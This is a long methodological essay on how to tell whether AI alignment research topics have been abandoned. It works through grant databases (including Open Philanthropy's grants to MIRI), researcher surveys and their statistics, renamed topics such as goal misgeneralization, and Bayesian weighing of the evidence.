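Recipients had as much to spend in 2018 as in 2017, but funding seems to collapse in 2018 when grants are counted by award date. If each grant is instead spread over the years it covers, the total falls by 56% in 2020. Without the OpenAI grant, it rises by 82% that year, so any claim about whether funding rose or fell between 2019 and 2020 would depend on that one grant.

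The coding is even less useful for studying a particular topic. Of the $47.0 million in this table, $44.6 million (95%) was unrestricted, and the remainder went to "technical research on potential risks" without a named topic. Based on these descriptions alone, anywhere from none to all of the money could have gone to interpretability or agent foundations.

### Four grants to MIRI

Assigning each organisation's money to the topic it is best known for would narrow that range, but may be inaccurate. The grants to MIRI are a good test of this method because they span several years and the funder explained its reasons for them.

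Before the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy had its own technical advisers and eight outside academics review five recent pieces of MIRI's agent foundations research. It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other directions Open Philanthropy might fund. It thought it could justify giving anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000.

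The funder gave several reasons for paying even that much. Few people were qualified to judge the work, so its own assessment might be wrong. It also expected MIRI to bring new people into the field, and thought MIRI deserved credit for describing the value alignment problem early. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

The $3.75 million grant came 14 months later. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* cites a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had also made other AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It remained sceptical of the research overall,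 but aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.

A committee set the amounts of the next two grants by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy wrote in both *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) and its 2020 announcement that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In November 2019, it increased that year's grant and replaced the original figure on the page, so copies saved before and after the change will show different amounts. MIRI (2020) put the second half of the 2019 grant at about $1.06 million, which suggests that the original total was about $2.1 million and the increase was roughly $0.5 million.

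Spread over the years they covered, Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI rose from $0.5 million in 2016 to about $5.2 million in 2020. MIRI calculated an average of $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, or about 60% of its expected budgets. The increase is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to think more highly of agent foundations, since the yearly amount more than tripled after 2017 without any reported change in the basic case for or against the grants.

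The series also doesn't measure how much money agent foundations received. MIRI could spend general support on any of its work, including the second research programme, on machine learning, that it announced in May 2016. Other funders supplied the rest of its budget, and people elsewhere also worked on agent foundations.

The gap after 2020 is also hard to interpret, because an organisation with large reserves can operate for years without appearing in a grant database. MIRI (2025) explained that generous support in 2020 and 2021 had allowed it to go six years without a fundraiser. MIRI (2024) still expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024.

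By 2024 MIRI had turned to communications and policy, and it didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also fund the new work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser, including $1.6 million in matching money from SFF, then $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

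These gifts add up to $16.3 million, more than all four Open Philanthropy grants together ($14.6 million). Anyone who counted all of MIRI's income as funding for agent foundations would conclude that the topic had just had its best year. Coders therefore need to check what each recipient was working on when it received the grant. The SFF analysis covered only the last two years of each organisation's work because many earlier recipients had switched to AI.

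### What funders ask for

A call for proposals shows what a funder wants before it has chosen any projects. According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) published a call in 2025 that offered $40 million for technical safety research and listed 21 research areas. A topic's inclusion in the list is evidence that the funder wanted proposals about it, but not that anyone applied or received a grant.

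To compare a call with its results, one would code the resulting grants under the same 21 areas and calculate each area's share of the grants and of the money. Open Philanthropy's listing didn't have a column for the call behind each grant, so outsiders would have to match grants to the call by date and description. They would probably include some unrelated grants and miss any that the funder hadn't published.

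Even a perfect match wouldn't explain an area with no grants. Perhaps nobody applied, or the applications were weak, or good applicants had already found money elsewhere. The number of applications in each area would help distinguish these cases. If 40 people applied to study a topic and none received a grant, researchers were still interested in it.

Funds that take applications on any subject within a broad field may be a better guide to what researchers want to do. The Transformative AI Fund plans to work this way, and EA Funds expects many of its best grants to be for projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. Its quarterly reports will break grants down by cause area, but a breakdown of applications would be more useful for this purpose.

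### Funders named in papers

Acknowledgements in papers provide a partial check on grant records. The three-conference tracker counted 120 safety papers that credited Open Philanthropy, 10 the LTFF and eight the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funds safety research. The ranking is consistent with Open Philanthropy's size in the grant databases. But the LTFF often paid for training and early projects, which may never lead to a conference paper, so the count isn't a fair measure of what each funder achieved.

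Acknowledgements can also show what unrestricted money paid for. If a database has no grants for a topic but several papers on it acknowledge the same funder, the money probably came from general support or from a grant with a vague description. The tracker's topic labels and acknowledgements would allow this comparison for the larger topics, but the small ones have too little data. About 5% of the safety papers with retrievable text acknowledge Open Philanthropy, and at that rate only one or two of the tracker's 27 agent foundations papers would.

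The search covered only the first part of the acknowledgements, so it could have missed funders named later. Regrants can also hide the original source. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $660,000 for MATS, and a fellow whose stipend came from that money might thank only MATS.

### Money that the databases miss

Grant databases don't include companies' spending on their own safety teams, so a topic could lose all its philanthropic funding while its total budget grew. Much government money is also missing. Private gifts become public only if someone announces them, as MIRI did. In its 2021 payout report, the LTFF mentioned referring two grants worth $120,000 to private funders, which someone using only its database would have no reason to look for.

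Grant databases also omit rejected and delayed applications. The LTFF once put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met its standard, because it was unsure of its future income. A drop in grants at such a time would reflect the fund's finances, and just as many good researchers might still be applying.

Late disclosure makes funding in recent years look lower than it was. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) at first found a steady decline in effective altruist grantmaking since 2022, but the 2025 figure was partly a projection. For GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, the update doubled the grants from the first half of the year, which gave a total about $155 million below the $350 million that GiveWell expected to grant.

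Readers then supplied more funders and better figures, and one warned that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The author added estimates for unpublished grants and withdrew the conclusion that overall funding was falling. The new figures for 2024 and 2025 are more complete, but the author cautioned that they can't be compared with earlier years because those weren't corrected in the same way. A fairer comparison would count, for every year, only the grants that each funder published within a fixed period after the award, such as 12 months. This requires dated copies of the database, because the award date doesn't show when a grant became public.

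## Surveying researchers

Researchers can say why they took up or left a topic, which a list of papers or grants rarely shows. But only a few surveys have covered individual alignment topics, and nobody seems to have asked the same population the same questions about them twice.

### Work, opinion and reputation

A survey can measure whether researchers work on a topic, whether they find it promising, or whether they think their colleagues find it promising. Only answers about their own work can show directly that researchers are leaving a topic. Someone who spent most of last year on debate and now spends no time on it has left the topic, even if they still find it promising.

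Researchers' opinions about a topic's promise don't always match what they work on. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They found that 82% wanted their field to give more weight to insights from other disciplines. They suggested that there wasn't already more interdisciplinary work because few people knew how to get results from it.

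A topic's reputation is what researchers think their colleagues believe about it. A poor reputation can contribute to a topic's decline, but it isn't evidence of one. Michael and colleagues point out that a junior researcher may avoid a topic they consider important because they expect trouble getting work on it past reviewers.

### Alignment researchers in 2024

In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, posted a short, anonymous *Survey for alignment researchers* on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It offered to give $40 to charity for each respondent who was working on alignment with grant funding. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 respondents. Because the call was open, there is no count of people invited and therefore no response rate.

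Respondents rated broad groups of research directions, based on the 2023 Shallow Review, on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that evaluations and interpretability received the highest ratings. Methods for changing a model's behaviour, such as removing deception or editing a trained model, came next, followed by plans to have AI systems solve alignment. Theoretical work, including corrigibility and provably safe designs, came last.

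AE Studio had no obvious reason to want this result, since it favours neglected approaches and would have classed most of them as theory. It warned against concluding that theorists should stop. The respondents also doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches, so some may have rated theory poorly and still wanted people to try new approaches.

Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Many of the people rating a topic that peaked before 2022 would therefore have entered the field after its peak. Their ratings are useful for predicting what newcomers will choose, but they can't show why earlier researchers left.

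### Expert ratings in 2025

For *Expert Survey*, a project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided AI safety and security research into 105 areas and mainly invited researchers whose papers they had chosen as examples of those areas. They contacted 470 researchers in December 2024 and another 45 in February 2025. By 4 March, 53 of the 515 had rated at least one area, a response rate of 10.3% (the paper gives 10.6%).

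Respondents chose the categories they knew about, then said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

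O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement. These are some of the areas closest to the topics in other studies:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 | 13 |
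| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 | 15 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 | 32 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 | 47 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 | 53 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 | 60 |

Embedded agency is the part of agent foundations that studies agents within the world they reason about. Experts rated it almost the same as feature and circuit analysis, a central part of mechanistic interpretability. But the three-conference tracker contains far more papers on interpretability than on agent foundations, so expert ratings are evidently a poor guide to how much people publish.

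The nine people who rated iterated amplification agreed, on average, that it was important, although LessWrong posts about it had nearly stopped by then. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that some people still believed in the idea.

The ranks are fragile. The top area, on forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, received three importance ratings, all 5. If one of those respondents had answered 3, it would have ranked sixth. Feature and circuit analysis received seven importance ratings, with a variance of 2.95. Ratings of 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1 would give exactly that variance and the published average, so respondents may have disagreed sharply even though the average was middling. A 95% interval for that average runs from about 1.8 to the top of the scale.

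The wording also disadvantages some topics. A mathematical problem that needs ten years of work by a few people would score badly on tractability, even with respondents who think it the best use of those people's time. And the introduction told respondents that their answers would help guide funders, which gave them a reason to rate their own areas generously. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous.

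AE Studio's 2024 survey asked about interpretability as a whole, which ranked near the top. In 2025, O'Brien's team divided it into several areas, one of which came 13th and another 60th out of 76. The respondents, scale and wording also differed, so the two results can't be compared to identify a trend.

### Polls and interviews

No 2026 survey seems to have asked alignment researchers to rate a list of topics. The nearest thing is a series of forum polls about disputed claims. A commenter on the June round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, said that people use "AI alignment" in very different senses, and that those interested in decision theory and agent foundations usually mean something more sophisticated. If so, two groups could give opposite answers to a question about alignment only because they define the term differently.

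For the July round described in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) also questioned a panel of 14 alignment researchers (15 in the LessWrong version) and promised a report comparing their answers with those of forum readers. One statement in the poll was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. A researcher who agrees might give up on interpretability or start looking for better tools, so even a large shift in the answers wouldn't show whether researchers were moving towards interpretability or away from it.

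Interviews can bring out such reasons. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises conversations with 17 people about how AI might cause a disaster and what could prevent it. Not everyone discussed every subject, and the author cautions that respondents who didn't express a view didn't necessarily reject it. Comparing how many people mention a topic in two rounds of interviews would therefore be a bad way to measure changes in its support.

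AI Impacts surveys AI researchers in general and asks about safety research, but O'Brien and colleagues note that it covers attitudes to AI safety only as a whole. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* used AI Impacts' data and found that researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. A survey of a field that is taking on many beginners could therefore show rising support even if no one had changed their mind.

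### How well do researchers know their colleagues' views?

Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022. Researchers were eligible if they had at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, and 327 of them, about 5%, responded. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
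|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| Most recent research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% |

Researchers thought that nearly half their colleagues believed in scaling, but only about one in six did. They also underestimated how many doubted the work on explainable models. Those who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error of any group.

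Respondents weren't a random sample. The United States accounted for 58% of them but 35% of the main professional association's members, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. This could have affected the size of the gaps, but only a very strong bias could account for a 30-point error.

A researcher's remark that "nobody believes in" a topic is weak evidence of what other researchers think, even if the speaker is sure. It may reflect only the views of people the speaker talks to, or an opinion that everyone attributes to everyone else. Alignment researchers may be better judges of their colleagues' opinions. In AE Studio's survey, they predicted their community's ranking of research directions quite accurately, but wrongly expected most colleagues to think that human-level AI was less than five years away.

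A topic that ranks last in a survey may still have supporters. Ten people are enough to keep a research programme going, but if only ten people in a field of 600 favour a topic, a random sample of 125 would miss all of them about 9% of the time.

The phrase "on the wrong track" is also ambiguous. One NLP respondent asked whether it meant asking the wrong question or finding the wrong solutions. Someone who objects only to the solutions might be about to try a new method on the same question.

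### Is a ten-point fall real?

Suppose that 30 of 100 respondents favour a topic in one wave of a survey, and 20 of another 100 favour it in the next. If both groups are random samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.061.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 12 percentage points. The true change could be anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 2, so this survey can't establish that support fell. A survey would need about 290 people in each wave to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 30% to 20%.

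That is a lot to ask of a field with only several hundred members. The small size does help a little, because each sample covers a larger part of the population than the usual formula assumes. For *n* respondents from a population of *N*, the margin shrinks by a factor of

√((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 respondents from a field of 600, the finite population correction factor is 0.91, which reduces the margin of error from 12 points to 11. With 300 respondents in each wave, the margin falls from 7 points to 5.

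This correction doesn't make up for a biased sample. If only half the field answers, and the half that doesn't has lost interest in the subject, the estimate will be wrong even though its margin of error is small.

Asking the same people both times is more effective. Suppose that 100 people answer in both waves, and that 14 of them stop favouring the topic while 4 start. Support again falls from 30 to 20, but the standard error is now

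√(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)²/100)/100 = 0.041,

which gives a margin of 8 points. The fall is between 2 and 18 points, even without the correction for a small field. The gain comes from removing the chance differences between two separate groups of people.

### People who don't answer and people nobody asks

Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. If 30% of respondents favour a topic and 10.3% of invitees respond, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 3% to 93%. Neither extreme is likely, but much smaller differences between respondents and non-respondents can create a false trend.

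In a hypothetical field of 600 people, 150 favour a certain topic throughout two survey waves. In the first wave, 30 of them and 70 others answer, so measured support is 30%. By the second, the topic's supporters are tired of defending it and only 20 answer, along with 80 others. Measured support drops by ten points even though no one has changed their mind, because the supporters' response rate fell from 20% to 13%.

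Survey results also depend on who is recruited. A reader of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* pointed to another survey of effective altruists that ranked causes differently. AE Studio thought the rankings differed mainly because its own survey had sought people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, while the other included a much wider group. If two organisations surveyed "the community" a few years apart, a difference like this could easily be mistaken for a change of opinion.

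Some respondents may not give their real views. One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about giving their real probabilities in a 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers. Researchers might also be reluctant to defend a topic that their employer or funder has turned against.

Most surveys also miss people who have left the field, which can bias the results in either direction. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers favour a topic, and 15 of those 30 leave the field when their grants end. A later survey would show support falling from 30% to 18% (15 of the remaining 85), even if nobody had changed their mind.

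A declining topic's average rating can also rise because researchers leave it. If only specialists rate a topic, as in the 2025 expert survey, ten of them might give it 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, an average of 3.3. If the five who rated it 2 or lower then move to other subjects and stop rating it, the average rises to 4.8, even though the topic has lost half its specialists.

### A survey that could detect abandonment

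To find out whether people have given up on a question, a survey has to follow those who used to work on it. Papers, tagged posts and grants from the topic's busiest years supply their names. O'Brien's team did something similar by inviting the authors of example papers, some of them several years old, but asked for opinions about the areas instead of what the authors had worked on since. A better design would work like this:

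1. List everyone who contributed to the topic in a fixed period, including people who have since left alignment research. For a small topic, invite all of them.
2. Add a random sample of current researchers, to find newcomers who took up the question without joining the original group.
3. Describe the question in plain words and leave out the topic's name. Ask how much working time each person spent on it in the past 12 months and in their busiest year.
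4. Ask those who stopped why they did, what they do now, and whether they know anyone who still works on the question. Contact the people they name.
5. Ask about promise and about colleagues' opinions separately, after the questions about work, so that a topic's reputation doesn't influence the other answers.
6. Repeat the survey every year or two with the same people and a new sample of current researchers. Keep the old wording. If a question has to change, give half the respondents the old version and half the new one for one wave.

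Analysts could not follow individuals over time if answers were fully anonymous. An outside organisation could instead hold the list of names and give the analysts only code numbers. It would also have to withhold some details, since "left a theory group in 2024" might identify one person in a field this small.

Suppose that 40 people contributed to a topic at its peak and 32 of them answer a survey. Six still work on it under the old name, 14 work on the same question under another name, and 12 have stopped. Twenty of the 32 are still working on the question, but a survey that asked only about the old name would suggest that 26 had left.

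If all 32 respondents had stopped working on the research question, the most important thing to find out would be whether the eight people who didn't answer had stopped too. A search for their recent papers, posts and job descriptions would probably settle most of those cases, and someone who had ignored a long questionnaire might reply to a one-line email asking "Do you still work on this?" The search would also have to include any newcomers who had taken up the question.

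## Testing whether a fall in counts means abandonment

When a topic's count falls, abandonment is one of at least ten possible explanations. Each should leave a different trace.

| Explanation | Trace it should leave | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The total grew | The topic's share falls while its count holds or rises | Counts and shares from the same corpus |
| A new name | Later papers on the same question cite the old ones but use another term | Related-work sections, footnotes, citing papers |
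| A split or merger | The old authors turn up in several smaller topics, or in a larger one with people from elsewhere | The same papers labelled under the old and new topic lists |
| A move to another venue | One venue's count drops as another's rises | Workshops, journals, forums, other repositories |
| Unpublished company work | Company authors stop publishing but keep their jobs, while university papers continue | Staff pages, job advertisements, company reports |
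| Absorption into ordinary practice | Papers about other things use the method, often without citing its source | Full-text search |
| A better method for the same problem | New papers state the same problem and compare their results with the old method's | Introductions and results tables |
| A finished question | Papers stop after a particular result, which later work treats as settled | Reviews, textbooks, citations to that result |
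| A pause | People say what they are waiting for and still list the problem as open | Lists of open problems, interviews |
| Abandonment | The authors work on other questions, no newcomers arrive and the problem stays unsolved | All of the above |

Several of these can be true at once. Half of a topic's researchers might adopt a new name while the other half leave.

### Falls that come from the records

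A change in a repository's rules can suddenly lower a count. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors can submit them. The Decoder reports that arXiv was responding to a large number of such papers, many generated with AI. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that they were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

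The rule will affect some topics far more than others. For example, a conceptual topic and an experimental topic might each have 100 arXiv papers a year, including 40 reviews and position papers on the conceptual topic and four on the experimental one. If only a quarter of those reviews and position papers now reach arXiv, the counts fall to 70 and 97, even though researchers are doing as much work as before. Some of the missing papers will be posted elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, has invited Stanford authors to deposit theirs. Excluding reviews and position papers from the counts for every year removes the problem.

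An apparent fall can also come from unreliable catalogue data. *From inference to prediction* (2026) warns that OpenAlex's figures for 2002 are unreliable, partly because they include a backlog of conference proceedings from the 1990s. Such a backlog can inflate one year's count and make the next year's look like a decline.

A fall in share can be mistaken for a retreat even when the figures are correct. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that the 15 most active companies took part in around 25% of AI papers on arXiv between 2015 and 2019, but just under 20% in early 2020. The companies were publishing as much as before, and their share fell because everyone else was publishing more.

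### Neural computing on arXiv

In the same data, topics associated with cs.NE, arXiv's category for neural and evolutionary computing, lost ground during the 2010s, even as neural networks took over much of AI. Taken literally, the figures would mean that researchers lost interest in neural computing just as it was succeeding.

Klinger and his co-authors downloaded 1.84 million arXiv articles, picked out those about AI, and used software to find groups of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. The software found 750 of these groups, or "topics", and they discarded at least 193 as too common or too hard to interpret. They matched each remaining topic to the arXiv category where it was most over-represented, dividing the topic's share of each category by its share of all the AI papers. For example, a topic that makes up 3% of cs.NE and 1% of all the AI papers has a ratio of 3 for cs.NE.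 The trend for cs.NE is the share of each year's topic occurrences that came from the topics matched to it.

Klinger and colleagues suggest that cs.NE declined because researchers developed many deep learning techniques in applied areas such as computer vision and language. Topics matched to the categories for those two areas grew rapidly over the same period. If this is right, the work moved to other arXiv categories and became ordinary practice there.

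The falling share of papers on cs.NE topics does not by itself show that researchers abandoned them. Because 94% of the AI papers in the corpus date from after 2012, these topics could have lost most of their share and still appeared in more papers every year.

It is also unclear how closely the topics relate to neural computing. The paper lists four randomly chosen cs.NE topics, none of which contains the word "neural". One consists of the words "development", "engineering", "prototype", "creation" and "organization", and another includes "building", "paper" and "presents". The decline may therefore partly reflect a change in how people write abstracts. A general topic about neural networks might even have been excluded for being too common, since topics that appeared in more than 10% of the corpus were discarded.

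Neural methods spread, so abandonment is the wrong explanation here. To test whether researchers moved, one could count papers by the categories their authors chose. The count should separate a paper's main category from its additional ones, because the four core AI categories contain about 139,000 entries but only 89,000 different papers. One could then list the people who posted neural network papers in cs.NE around 2011 and check which categories they used five years later. If most had stayed in cs.NE, the growth in vision and language must have come from other people.

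### Did the aim of alignment fall with RLHF?

For *Paper Espresso*, Du and colleagues tracked keywords in papers popular on Hugging Face. In mid-2024, RLHF was a keyword in about 25% of the reinforcement learning papers. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a newer training method, then quickly displaced it, reaching about 65% by early 2025. Du and colleagues call this a clear pivot from training on preferences to training on rewards that a computer can verify.

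The two keywords refer to different parts of training. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's preferences between answers. GRPO is a way of using a reward from any source. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A paper could use GRPO with a reward learned from human preferences and be counted under both keywords. A more direct alternative to RLHF is RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, such as by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem.

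RLVR and RLHF also tend to serve different purposes. The surge in reinforcement learning came from attempts to make language models reason better, while RLHF is mainly used to make them behave as people want. Many of the new papers may therefore have added to the total without replacing any work on alignment. If monthly reinforcement learning papers rose from 20 to 80, and the RLHF papers among them from five to eight (invented numbers), RLHF's share would fall from 25% to 10% even though its count rose by 60%.

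The keywords are another reason for caution. Each paper gets only four to six, so a newer method can easily displace one that has become routine. The sample is also small, with 1,268 reinforcement learning papers over 35 months, or about 36 a month, and probably fewer before the surge. The 25% for RLHF may therefore represent fewer than ten papers a month.

Among papers on large language models, RLHF declined along with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a simpler way to train on the same kind of data. This suggests a real loss of interest in training on preferences, because DPO should have risen if researchers had only been switching to it from RLHF.

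But training on human preferences is only one way to align a model. Silva found that alignment training, a category that isn't tied to one method, grew as chat models spread. This doesn't rule out a dip after mid-2024, but it gives no sign that work on aligning models fell as steeply as RLHF's share of reinforcement learning papers.

The three-conference tracker's public labels could give a better answer. An analyst could count the tracker's alignment training papers for each year and sort them by the source of the reward, such as human preferences, feedback from another model, written rules or automatic checks. If the total stayed steady while the number of human preferences papers fell, that would mean researchers had changed methods but kept the same aim.

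It would also help to read a random sample of GRPO papers and note the purpose of each. Even if only one in ten was about alignment, those papers would make up 6.5% of reinforcement learning papers, about a quarter of RLHF's share in mid-2024.

### An alignment problem that changed its name

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often skipped the coin, because it had kept its abilities but was pursuing the wrong goal.

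An earlier version of the paper called this "objective robustness failure". The team later adopted "goal misgeneralization" from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others. The team said they switched because the new term was harder to confuse with reward misspecification, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing, and because they didn't want two names for the same phenomenon.

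A search for the old name would suggest that the topic died soon after it began, but later work is easy to find under the new name. The 2022 paper called for ways to prevent the problem and for research on how likely it is in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) took its definition from Langosco's team and proposed a remedy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared two training objectives and showed that the problem can occur when training approximately maximises the agent's average reward, but not when it minimises the agent's worst-case regret, the gap between the reward it gets and the best it could have got. In simulated grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were also more resistant to the problem. These papers show that people were still working on the question, though not how much work there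 was.

The preprint dates from May 2021, but its current title uses the 2022 term "goal misgeneralization". A count based on current titles would therefore date the term a year too early, and might not show that the paper had an earlier title.

A paper's related-work section is often the best place to find other search terms. Langosco and colleagues mention "reward-result gap", a 2018 term for the difference between what a model was trained to do and what it seems to be pursuing. They also list "inner alignment", "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers" from discussions of mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve a goal.

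Some researchers treat mesa-optimisation as a separate subject from goal misgeneralisation, because a model can pursue the wrong goal without running an internal search. On that view, adding together papers on both would overstate how much work continued on goal misgeneralisation. The same researchers acknowledge that, under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimisation, its misaligned form may be the same thing as goal misgeneralisation. Anyone counting papers therefore has to choose a definition and apply it to every year.

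### Pauses that looked like endings

While it lasts, a pause in research can be impossible to distinguish from abandonment. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), a study of machine learning papers, found that interest in neural networks fell as support vector machines, a more efficient alternative, became popular from the mid-1990s. Interest later returned, but an observer in 2000 could reasonably have concluded that a better method had replaced neural networks.

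Klinger and co-authors explain why deep learning was able to return. Researchers had introduced many of its key ideas by the 1980s, but they couldn't use them on a large scale until suitable hardware, software and data became available in the 2010s. If people stop working on a topic because they lack something specific, the topic may revive once they have it.

Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022), in *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, looked for similar patterns in 257,000 papers from 1990 to early 2022. They grouped subjects that often appeared together into themes. For each of seven periods, they measured how strongly a theme was connected to other themes and how closely its subjects were connected to one another. They called a theme "emerging or declining" if it scored low on both measures and a "motor" theme if it scored high on both.

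The machine learning theme was a motor theme in 1990–94, declining in 2005–09 and a motor theme again in 2020–22, so a prediction in 2009 that it would end would have been wrong. The expert systems theme, which covers programs built on rules and symbols, was declining in all seven periods. The study attributes this to researchers moving to methods based on probability. Even a 30-year decline may therefore only mean that researchers found a method they preferred.

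These classifications describe connections between subjects, so they don't show that the number of papers fell. Themes can also drop out for technical reasons. Data mining was a motor theme in 2010–14 and then disappeared from the results, which Belfiore and colleagues attribute to the sensitivity of their software, which found only six to nine themes in each period.

A theme can also recover under the same name but with different content. The robots theme was declining in 2000–04 and became a motor theme in the next period, after it came to include neural networks. Its recovery therefore doesn't show that anyone had gone back to the older methods.

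### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that can end an investigation quickly.

1. Repair the data. Use the same venues, kinds of document and labelling rules for every year, and leave out incomplete years. Calculate both the count and the share. Then check whether chance could explain the fall. If papers appear independently, a drop from 60 to 30 is about 3.2 times its standard error (30/√90), while a drop from six to three is only as large as its standard error (3/√9).
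2. Search under later names. Write the research question in one sentence without using the topic's name. Collect possible terms from papers that cite the founding work, then search for both old and new terms in every year. Read a sample of the results to make sure that they address the same question.
3. Follow the core authors. Choose them by a fixed rule, such as everyone with at least two papers in the topic's three busiest years. Look up their recent work and record whether each is working on the same question, a related one or something else, or can't be found. Do the same for authors from a topic that hasn't declined, because people leave healthy topics too. If half of that group has also moved on, then losing half of the core authors is nothing unusual.
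4. Check other venues and organisations. Look at workshops, journals, forums, company reports and job advertisements. Conference counts leave these out, which is probably one reason why control looks so much smaller in them than on LessWrong. Look for newcomers as well, since they can keep a question alive after its founders leave.
5. Look for stated reasons. Authors may say that a question is solved, that an approach failed, that money ran out or that they are waiting for better models. For example, Belfiore's team found that a theme covering reasoning and intelligent agents disappeared after 2004, and they cite a 2007 editorial called "Where are all the Intelligent Agents?" People may prefer to say that they moved on to something better than that they failed, so it helps to ask someone who stayed.
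6. Judge the name, the method and the question separately, and give the period. "RLHF's share of popular reinforcement learning papers fell after mid-2024" is a claim that Du and colleagues' data can support. "Researchers gave up on alignment" is a different claim and needs different evidence.

For a small topic, tracking what the core authors did next will often be the most informative step. They may have continued the work under a new name that the searches missed, started publishing in another venue, or joined a company that publishes little. This works less well for a topic with thousands of authors, although a random sample of 50 would still give a rough answer.

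### Weighing the evidence

Few investigations will find proof, so it is useful to work out how far each piece of evidence should change an opinion. Bayes' rule does this most simply with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if people abandoned the question, divided by the probability of seeing it if they didn't. All the numbers below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

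Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% probability that a topic has been abandoned, which is odds of 0.25, and then learns that its paper count has halved. If this happens to 90% of abandoned topics and 60% of topics that haven't been abandoned, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The odds become 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. The probability rises by only seven percentage points because a paper count can halve for many other reasons.

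Next, they find that the core authors have stopped working on the question under any name. If, among topics whose counts have halved, this is true of 80% of abandoned topics and 10% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds of abandonment rise to 0.375 × 8 = 3, a probability of 75%.

The same calculation is easier to picture with 1,000 topics:

| | Abandoned | Not abandoned | Proportion abandoned |
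|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Count halved | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Count halved and core authors stopped | 144 | 48 | 75% |

A quarter of the topics in the last row have not been abandoned. Newcomers may have taken them over, or their founders may be waiting for something they need.

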